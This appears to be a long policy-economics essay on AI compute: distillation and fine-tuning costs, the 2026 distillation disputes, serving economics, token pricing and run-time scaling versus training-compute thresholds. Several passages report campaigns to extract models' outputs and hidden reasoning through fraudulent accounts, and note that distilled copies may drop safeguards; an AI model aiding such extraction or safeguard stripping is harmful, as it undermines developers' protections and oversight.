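Downloading a model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over six hours. A small developer that downloads the model gets all its abilities, usually a few months after the best closed models had them. The developer still needs dozens of expensive chips to run it. It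 also lacks the training data and the experience of building the model, so it can't make the next one.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of chosen examples. Suppose a developer takes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trains it on 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, going through them five times. That is 25 million tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^7) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

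This takes 3.3 H100-hours and costs about $11 at the speed and reserved price used earlier. Failed attempts cost extra, and finding good examples may cost far more than the computing. The developer gets a model suited to its own purpose, but a small set of examples can't add much knowledge that the original model lacked.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a legitimate and widely used method, and says leading laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts distillation as authorised in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) if it happens within a company or under an open model's permissive licence.

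The teacher's owner can train the student on the teacher's internal calculations, or on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A customer usually sees only the finished text. This text is still useful because it samples what the teacher tends to write, but *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) points out that such samples often miss much of the teacher's range of outputs.

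The small developer pays for the teacher model's answers and for training the student model. Sometimes the answers are free, because researchers have published large collections of them for others to train on.

In early 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* introduced a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several small open models, called students, on R1's worked solutions. *AraReasoner* (2025), a study of Arabic language tasks, describes four of these students, which have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The largest reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several standard tests. It has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters. R1 uses only 37 billion of those on each token, though, so using the student instead saves a lot of memory but little computation per token.

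In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 per cent. Some of its performance came from making it work longer on each question, which raised its score on one test from 50 to 57 per cent.

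The Qwen model must already have had most of the mathematical ability it needed, because a thousand examples are too few to teach mathematics from scratch. The examples taught it to reason at length. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the reasoning in the original examples came from Google's Gemini, and a later version used reasoning from R1. So s1 relied on two models that other companies had paid to train.

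### Where students fall short

Most attempts to repeat R1's result have tested students on mathematics and code, as *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) notes. Students look weaker on unfamiliar tasks. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), researchers trained a student with 8 billion parameters on 37 successful examples from its teacher, then tested both models on 44 tasks of a kind the student hadn't seen. The teacher completed 20, while the student completed about half as many, 9 in one run and 11 in another.

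Counting tasks the student completed in either run raises its score to 70 per cent of the teacher's, but this gives the student two tries and the teacher one. With so few tasks and training examples, the experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

A good teacher can also reason in a way that doesn't suit its student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. Both teachers averaged about 59 per cent on a set of tests, but the concise teacher's student scored 56.9 per cent and the other teacher's student scored 59.0, probably because the shorter solutions skipped steps the student needed. Longer reasoning isn't always better, though. On 18 hard tasks in *Interaction Scaling*, the student succeeded 44 per cent of the time with its reasoning capped at 1,500 characters and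 17 per cent with a cap of 3,000.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) suggests that student models can imitate the appearance of a larger model's reasoning without fully reproducing the reasoning itself. People take longer on harder tasks, and R1 writes more. The correlation between human time and the length of R1's reasoning was 0.64. For the models distilled from R1 it was 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation. The difference between R1 and its students was barely statistically significant, and the comparison doesn't measure accuracy.

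The teacher's ability also limits the training data. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) had to drop any problem the teacher couldn't solve, because there was no correct solution to train on. On a narrow task, though, a small model can still outperform its teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* cites one that did so at extracting information from biomedical text.

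### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on the outputs of its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar allegations that month in a memo to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to OpenAI when *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported the claims. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

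Answers on this scale couldn't replace pre-training, but they could make a real difference to post-training. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would supply 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Even the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are 150 times the number of examples in s1.

The argument grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, but he gave no concrete evidence. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that on July 21 Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin denied rumours that K3 was a distilled model and said its improvement came from original design work. 李 also reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticised K3, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

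Several researchers made the same point in Dir.bg's *Разследване*. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute noted that Fable had been public only since July 1, which left about two weeks to collect the data, train K3 and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI said that results close to the frontier now also require reinforcement learning, which takes enormous amounts of compute.

Some evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 named Claude in a significant share of its answers about its identity. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it can't show how much K3 gained from that text or how the text got there. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks distillation was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it, and this view fits the public evidence best.

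In a joint advisory in September, US security agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the strategy of six Chinese developers, according to Caixin Global (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In an earlier statement, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). American developers have also distilled each other's models. Elon Musk, for example, has said that his company used OpenAI's models in developing Grok.

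On September 30, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. It could not tell whether all of them belonged to one group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). The campaign began on July 1 but peaked on those two days, more than a week after Moonshot released its K3 model, so the data collected then can't have contributed to K3.

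### Counting the compute behind a student

Suppose a large developer trains a teacher model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token. Training it on about 33 trillion tokens takes 10^26 operations. A small developer then trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes 10^23 operations. Most of the student's training text is ordinary, but the teacher generated 10 billion tokens of it, using two operations per parameter for each token.

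| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10^26 |
| Writing the teacher's 10 billion tokens | 10^22 |
| Training the student | 10^23 |

The student's own training takes 10^23 operations, about 0.1 per cent of the combined compute for teacher and student. It costs roughly $230,000 at the reserved chip price used earlier, while the teacher's costs $230 million. The student's run is a hundredth of the European threshold, and its developer looks like an ordinary customer to the company that rents out the chips. Neither that company nor a regulator could tell from the student's compute alone that part of its ability depends on a run a thousand times larger.

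Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would also be a misleading measure of the student. A student that completes half as many unfamiliar tasks as its teacher falls somewhere between a model trained with 10^26 operations and one trained on ordinary text alone with 10^23, and there is no standard way to convert its abilities into an equivalent amount of compute. If a thousand developers each trained a student from the same teacher, counting the teacher's compute for every student would give a combined total of about 10^29 operations, even though the teacher was trained only once.

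Fine-tuning hides even more of the compute behind a model. The $11 run described above used about a two-millionth of the European threshold, not counting the compute used to train the original model. Whether a law counts any of that earlier compute depends on its wording, and regulators would have trouble checking in any case. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to tell whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

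### Whether copying makes AI scale-neutral

Once someone has paid to develop an ability and exposed it, copying can make it close to scale-neutral. Similarly, water from an existing well is scale-neutral, although digging the well favours large farms. Unlike the water, a model isn't used up when people copy it. But small developers can't choose which abilities become available to them. Moonshot decided to publish K3's parameters. Anthropic sells access to Claude but not in China, and OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders have no answers to train on.

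Developers with access don't all gain in the same proportion. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much training compute the developer has. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and cites this as a reason for the export controls it has long supported. The companies Anthropic accuses are also not small. Moonshot, for example, was worth more than $20 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The evidence that copying helps people with little money comes mainly from open weights and experiments like s1.

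A model that copies another's abilities may also lack the original developer's precautions. Anthropic warns that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep its safeguards against helping with biological weapons or hacking. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives limited support to this warning. Distilled models gave stereotyped answers to ordinary questions 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for standard models, and toxic answers slightly more often, but they protected private information better. None of these results concerns weapons or hacking. Still, a developer that trains above a threshold can follow every rule and have no control over how a model distilled from its own behaves.

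Copying also depends on someone continuing to pay for new frontier models. Ball argues that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models and so slow progress. Caixin Global reports that a coalition including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft defended distillation in July as essential and ubiquitous. Both claims could be true. If cheap copies take enough customers from the leading developers, those developers will have less revenue to spend on the next training run, and their followers will have less to copy.

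## Serving a model and buying its output by the token

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but a copy is useless until someone runs it. Running a large model is cheaper per answer for busy operators, because a server costs the same per hour whether it is serving one person or a hundred. Companies that run models sell the output by the token, so a customer who needs a single answer can pay a cent or two instead of renting a server.

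### The smallest server that can hold a model

The chips that run a model have to hold all its parameters in memory. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100s. They fit on eight of the 96-gigabyte cards that the cloud company Akamai rents out. Its price list, *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*, offers one, two, four or eight of these cards for $3 an hour each. A small model may need only one card, but DeepSeek-V3 needs all eight, which cost $24 an hour or $576 a day.

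That leaves 97 gigabytes for the KV cache, a stored record of each conversation that the chips reread for every new token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) puts the cache at about 60 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3. The spare memory could hold about 1.6 million tokens, or 160 conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

Storing each parameter in half a byte would fit the model on four cards, for $12 an hour, but might make it less accurate. The largest open-weight models need far more cards. The 64 chips that Mozilla recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $209 an hour at the reserved H100 price used earlier, or $1.8 million a year. Few small businesses could pay that, but it is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a training run at California's threshold.

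### Why a busy server is cheaper

To produce a token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each one. Reading is the slow part. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading all 80 gigabytes of its memory takes 24 milliseconds. But if several users are waiting, the server can read the parameters once and produce the next token for all of them. The number of requests it handles together is called the batch size.

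Erdil starts with a simple formula for short conversations:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N)/(b × B) and 2 × N/C

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the batch size. B is the number of bytes a chip reads per second, and C is the number of operations it does per second. The first term is the time spent reading the parameters, which is shared across the batch, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic, which is done separately for each token.

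For Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per parameter, reading takes 0.123 chip-seconds. The arithmetic takes 0.0004, because an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on one-byte numbers. At $3.26 per chip-hour, the cost falls like this:

| Batch size | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $111 |
| 10 | $11.11 |
| 100 | $1.11 |
| 303 | $0.37 |
| 1,000 | $0.37 |

Reading the model's weights from memory and doing the arithmetic take equally long at a batch size of about 303. Increasing the batch size beyond that makes users wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

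These ideal figures leave out delays between chips and the time lost to starting each calculation. Erdil includes both in the full model, and also assumes that a small model saves time by drafting tokens for the large one to check. At $2 an hour per chip, the full model's best compromise between speed and cost for Llama 3.1 405B is eight chips and a batch size of 58, which gives each user 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens.

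*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the effect on real servers. Patil ran Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, on a pair of H100s that cost $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 when one request arrived each second and $0.87 when 25 did. Across six combinations of model and number format, the cost at the lightest load was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. On older A100 chips, it was 7.0 to 11.4 times. The tests used artificial requests of uniform length, so a real service's costs would differ, but its owner would still pay for the hours when few requests arrive.

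Serving each user faster reduces the saving. In one set-up that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* tested in August 2026, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. So answers that arrived ten times as fast took roughly 30 times as much chip time per token.

Long conversations also reduce a large service's advantage over a small one, because the server can read the parameters once for many users but must read a separate KV cache for each. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that the server must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $6 per million output tokens, however many other people are using the server.

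### How large services use their size

Mixture-of-experts models, which now include many of the largest open-weight models, need more users to reach their lowest cost. A single token uses only a few of the model's groups of parameters, known as experts, but different users' tokens need different ones. If each token uses one-sixteenth of the experts at random, the share that a server has to read for a batch of b tokens is:

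1 − (15/16)^b

Serving one user takes 6 per cent of the experts, serving 16 takes 64 per cent, and serving 64 takes 98 per cent. A moderately busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model while doing little arithmetic for each user. By the simple formula, DeepSeek-V3 reaches its lowest cost at a batch size of about 5,500, compared with 303 for Llama 3.1 405B. Erdil's full model also accounts for the value of speed, and its optimum for V3 is 54 chips and a batch size of 247. The cheapest way to serve the model therefore takes far more hardware than the minimum needed to hold it.

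In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for its own service. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the company spread the model's experts over many servers to allow larger batches. Over 24 hours, it used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, the day's use cost $87,072. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, those servers processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. Assigning the entire cost to output gives about $0.52 per million output tokens.

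If DeepSeek had charged the full price of its R1 model for all of that day's tokens, it would have taken in $562,027 and made a profit of 545 per cent of the cost. Actual revenue was much lower, because DeepSeek charged less for V3, offered most services free and cut prices at night. The calculation leaves out the costs of training and staff.

When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training. Renting all 278 servers for a full day would have cost $106,752, and using only those the service needed cut that bill by 18 per cent. A small operator who rents by the hour can also switch a server off, but usually has to pay for a whole server even when only a few people are using it.

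Running a model well also takes skill. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days of DeepSeek V4's release. Small operators benefit when engineers put such improvements into free software, but operators with their own engineers don't have to wait for that.

### Renting a server or paying by the token

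Suppose a company wants to use an open-weight model of DeepSeek-V3's size. It can rent Akamai's eight-card server for $576 a day or pay someone else by the token. The break-even volume is:

tokens per day = daily server cost ÷ price per token

Customers pay for input as well as output, but they pay less for input that the seller has cached from an earlier request. Suppose the company's requests have the same mix as DeepSeek's did, about 3.6 input tokens for every output token, with 56.3 per cent of the input cached. The table gives the break-even for R1 at its 2025 prices and for two closed OpenAI models at the late-2026 rates in *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). These figures leave out any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

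| Alternative to the server | Cost per million output tokens, including input | Break-even output per day | Output per second, all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | $3.35 | 172 million | 2,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $13.57 | 42 million | 490 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $67.85 | 8.5 million | 98 |

A company whose 200 employees each used 100,000 output tokens a day would need 20 million tokens a day. At R1's prices that costs $67 a day, about an eighth of the price of the server. The server looks better compared with the closed models, but that comparison holds only if the open-weight model does the company's work equally well.

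The server may not be able to produce 2,000 tokens a second. Patil's two H100s produced about 4,500 at full load, but they were running Mixtral, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion. DeepSeek's own servers generated 14,800 tokens a second each, but they had faster links between chips, and hundreds of them shared the work.

Competition among sellers makes it harder for small operators to save money by running their own servers. Erdil found that companies serving Llama 3 seemed to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent. To save money, someone who rents the same chips at the same price must therefore keep them more than half as busy as the seller does. Patil objects to rules such as "self-hosting is cheaper above 50M tokens/month" because which option is cheaper depends on how steadily the requests arrive.

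Apart from cost, some companies run a model themselves because they can't send their data to an outsider. Someone planning a crime also has a reason to do so, because a seller can inspect requests and refuse them. The high cost per token would hardly deter that person when an eight-card rental is $24 an hour, and a rental that small would not stand out to a cloud company looking for large training runs.

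### Who can buy, and at what price

Buyers avoid paying for an idle server because the seller combines their requests with those of other customers. At GPT-6 Sol's rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token question and a 1,000-token answer together cost 1.1 cents. A million such exchanges cost $11,000, a million times as much. Farmers can hire machinery in a similar way, but an hour of tractor use is a much larger unit than a token.

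Sellers and analysts are beginning to treat computing as a standard commodity. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy, which publishes reference prices for gas and electricity, announced daily prices for rented AI chips in the United States, per chip-hour and per million output tokens.

Large customers may pay less than the list price through bulk commitments, enterprise contracts and discounts for work that can wait, but most enterprise prices are secret (Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). Chip rental gives some idea of how large the difference can be. In mid-October 2026, one index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*). The two figures cover different samples, so not all of the 22 per cent difference is a discount. Even if large buyers paid half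 price for tokens, their advantage would be far smaller than the one a large farm gets from owning a tractor.

A buyer's technical skill may affect what it pays more than its bargaining power does. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) studied coding tasks in which about 90 per cent of the tokens were cached input. At Kimi K3's list prices, those tokens made up only 27 per cent of the cost, and fresh input cost about ten times as much per token. If the buyer's software had failed to reuse the cache, the same work would have cost about 3.4 times as much.

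Access isn't equal either, even though tokens can be bought in small amounts. Sellers limit how many requests an account can make per minute, and large customers can often negotiate higher limits. A developer can also reserve its strongest model for chosen customers or refuse to sell in some countries, as Anthropic does with Claude in China.

### Whether tokens are getting cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the price of running frontier models on those benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer.

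At those rates, a job that costs $100 today might cost $10 to $20 next year, while running next year's best model on a similar job might cost $300 to $1,800.

Zhu finds a much slower fall. He estimates that the price of a token from models of equal capability fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The estimate combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, but buyers got more for their money because better models arrived at similar prices.

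The two estimates partly measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure the fall in the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Suppose only a $10 model can pass a certain exam in January, and a new $1 model can pass it by December. The lowest price of passing has fallen by a factor of ten, even if the old model still costs $10.

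That doesn't explain the whole difference. When Zhu followed only the cheapest sufficiently capable model, the price still fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level of capability. His data also cover a later period. Half of the fall in his main index came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Rising chip rents may have contributed, though Zhu doesn't test this.

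His estimate also depends on which benchmarks are used. Leaving out six that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but under some methods it cut the estimated fall by more than half.

Buyers want to know the price of a finished job, which neither price per token nor price per benchmark run measures exactly. A model that costs half as much per token saves nothing if it uses twice as many tokens. The first version of Zhu's paper included a result for completed tasks, but he later withdrew it because the data didn't establish that the price had fallen. He cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. His task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute the estimate.

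### Equal prices and unequal gains

Even if every company paid the same price per token, some would get more from each token than others. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks done by up to 49 per cent of workers, but only after companies make complementary investments. These might include organising their records, hiring people who can connect the model to those records, and changing how employees work. Many of these investments cost about the same for a small company as for a large one.

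Suppose a company uses GPT-6 Sol to draft replies to customers. Each draft saves $1 of an employee's time and uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which together cost 1.1 cents. Connecting the model to customer records, testing it and training staff costs $20,000 a year. By the formula used for the tractor, the project breaks even at about 20,000 replies a year. A company with 2,000 replies would lose about $18,000 and one with 200,000 would gain about $178,000, with token costs accounting for almost none of the difference.

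A software company could build the system once and sell it to a thousand small businesses, which would bring the set-up cost down to $20 each, plus the cost of fitting the system to each business. The owner of a small shop could also paste letters into a chatbot and spend almost nothing on preparation. Large companies have more data and specialists, but a small one may find it easier to reorganise its work because fewer people have to agree.

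Figures on how many companies use AI don't show which of these effects is stronger, because a large company counts as a user if any of its departments uses AI. If every department in the economy had a 10 per cent chance of using AI, 10 per cent of companies with one department would be users, compared with 88 per cent of companies with 20. That gap would be due to the number of departments, not to how useful AI was to each one.

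Higher profits among companies that use AI than among those that don't would not necessarily be a gain from AI, because companies with good managers and well-kept records may be more likely to adopt it and would probably have done well anyway. A better test would give randomly chosen companies of different sizes the same access to AI and measure how much each one's output changed. If the percentage gain were the same at every size, AI output would be scale-neutral for buyers.

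## Buying capability with extra run-time compute

A buyer who pays by the token also decides how many tokens to use on each task, and the same model often gives a better answer when it uses more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists longer deliberation, multiple samples, search and verification among the ways to do this. If these methods work well enough, a model trained below a compute threshold could do what lawmakers expected only of models above it.

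### Ways to spend more

The simplest way to get more capability from extra run-time compute is to let the model reason for longer, which gives it a chance to notice mistakes and try another approach before it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling because each step builds on the ones before it.

In parallel scaling, the model makes several separate attempts at a task. A checker then picks out a correct one, or the user takes the most common answer. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

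A user can also run several agents at once, with one copy of the model handing parts of the job to others. This suits jobs that divide easily, but it doesn't always help. In an earlier test on unsolved mathematical conjectures, agents that could delegate did no better than a basic agent working alone.

Extra run-time compute usually brings diminishing returns. Experiments often show accuracy rising in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a pattern that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive. If ten times the compute raises a score from 50 to 60 per cent, reaching 70 takes a hundred times the original amount.

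### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 5 per cent chance per attempt and a price of $10 each, the results are:

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 5% |
| 10 | $100 | 40% |
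| 45 | $450 | 90% |
| 90 | $900 | 99% |

The user also has to know which attempt succeeded. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones. Only about 9 per cent of accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because they tend to fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a necessary fact will probably still lack it on the hundredth attempt. An average success rate can also be misleading when some problems are much harder than others. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 6 of 48 difficult mathematics problems in each of two runs. If it had had the same 12.5 per cent chance of solving every problem, the two runs together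 should have solved about 11 different problems, but they solved 8.

### What large budgets bought in 2026

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean to test five models on 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection of problems associated with mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, capped at $300 or 72 hours.

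GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none with the same budget.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with more money. They spent over $220,000 across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and Astra solved five conjectures in total:

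| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two did not need repeated attempts, but the last three benefited from them. If Astra has a one in three chance of solving conjecture 548 on each attempt, three attempts give it a 70 per cent chance and ten give it 98 per cent. But Astra failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, which is still compatible with an average chance of up to about 1.7 per cent per attempt. At a 1 per cent chance and $300 per attempt, a 90 per cent chance of solving one conjecture would take 230 attempts and cost $69,000.

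Some failures may have had more to do with Lean than with mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof of a different Erdős conjecture that took 1.2 million lines of code to write in Lean, mostly because it relied on a result that nobody had yet translated. Using a reliable checker can therefore add a lot of work.

Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists no costs for them, so they can't be used to separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget.

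### Trading training for run-time compute

The idea that training compute and run-time compute can replace each other comes partly from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs look ahead through possible moves, and looking further takes more run-time compute. Jones found that a program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the run-time compute. This trade-off held until the program was hardly looking ahead at all.

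Jones had expected a given gain to take much less run-time compute than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the program's play in all of them.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the comparison to language models and found that the exchange rate depends on the task:

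| Type of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in run-time compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

The last rate appeared only in coding problems and formal proofs. When checking answers was expensive, repeated attempts could make up for only about a tenfold difference in training compute. Even that may not be possible on tasks that need specific facts. Combining methods helps less than their separate gains would suggest, because the methods often fix the same mistakes.

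Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before companies began selling models trained to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares more recent models. To reach the same score on a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,000. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for ordinary language tasks. The difference in compute is probably smaller, since a model with less training usually has fewer parameters and does less work per token.

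At every token budget, the models with more training compute scored higher. Most of these comparisons mix models from different developers and dates, so better methods may explain some of the difference. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other, which allows a cleaner comparison. The larger model scored higher throughout. On a scientific coding test, its score also rose about five times as much per extra token. On another test, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it.

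Returns from extra run-time compute flattened for models in every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined. But on most tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising.

Developers can also design models for heavy run-time use. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that training such a model on more text than the usual formula recommends uses compute more efficiently. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models this way, and the saving in run-time compute matters more if each task takes a hundred attempts.

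### Who gains from spending more

Run-time compute is a divisible input, but whether the gain is proportional depends on how the task uses the tokens.

Repeated attempts are close to scale-neutral while the overall chance of success is low. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one success, which is nearly ten times as high. Small run-time budgets also add up, unlike small training budgets. A hundred people who each pay for one attempt are together as likely to get a success as one person who pays for a hundred.

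Long reasoning is harder to divide. Astra proved conjecture 571 in a single attempt that took 41 hours and cost $617. If two people had each run it for half that time, neither would have had a finished proof. Still, $617 is about a hundredth of the price of the tractor in the earlier example.

The total cost becomes a barrier on harder tasks. Few individuals would pay $69,000 for a good chance at one conjecture, while a large laboratory could spend that on each of the 63 that Astra failed to solve, or about $4.3 million in all. But success on any one task is a bounded measure, and Fogelson and colleagues expect small budgets to catch up on such measures. A rich operator eventually gains more by starting another task than by spending more on the first.

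This gives a small actor with a single aim an unusual advantage. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a million tasks, or $1,000 each, and a criminal spends $10,000 on one. The criminal can't match the company's output but spends ten times as much as the company on that task. The company could easily spend more on it if it knew which task to choose.

Concentrating money on one task works best when the attacker can check the results cheaply. A hacker can test attacks on a private copy of a program, where failures cost little and alert nobody. The working attacks on Firefox mentioned earlier cost only about $1,000 each. Someone designing a toxin would need slow, expensive laboratory work to check each design, so paying for a million designs would help little.

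### Ord's argument and the reply

These exchange rates are the basis of a well-known objection to compute thresholds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that run-time scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". His rule of thumb counts each tenfold increase in run-time compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute would then perform like one trained with:

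10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP

Ord rounds this to 10^27. The original model used a tenth of the European compute threshold, and its equivalent would be far above California's threshold.

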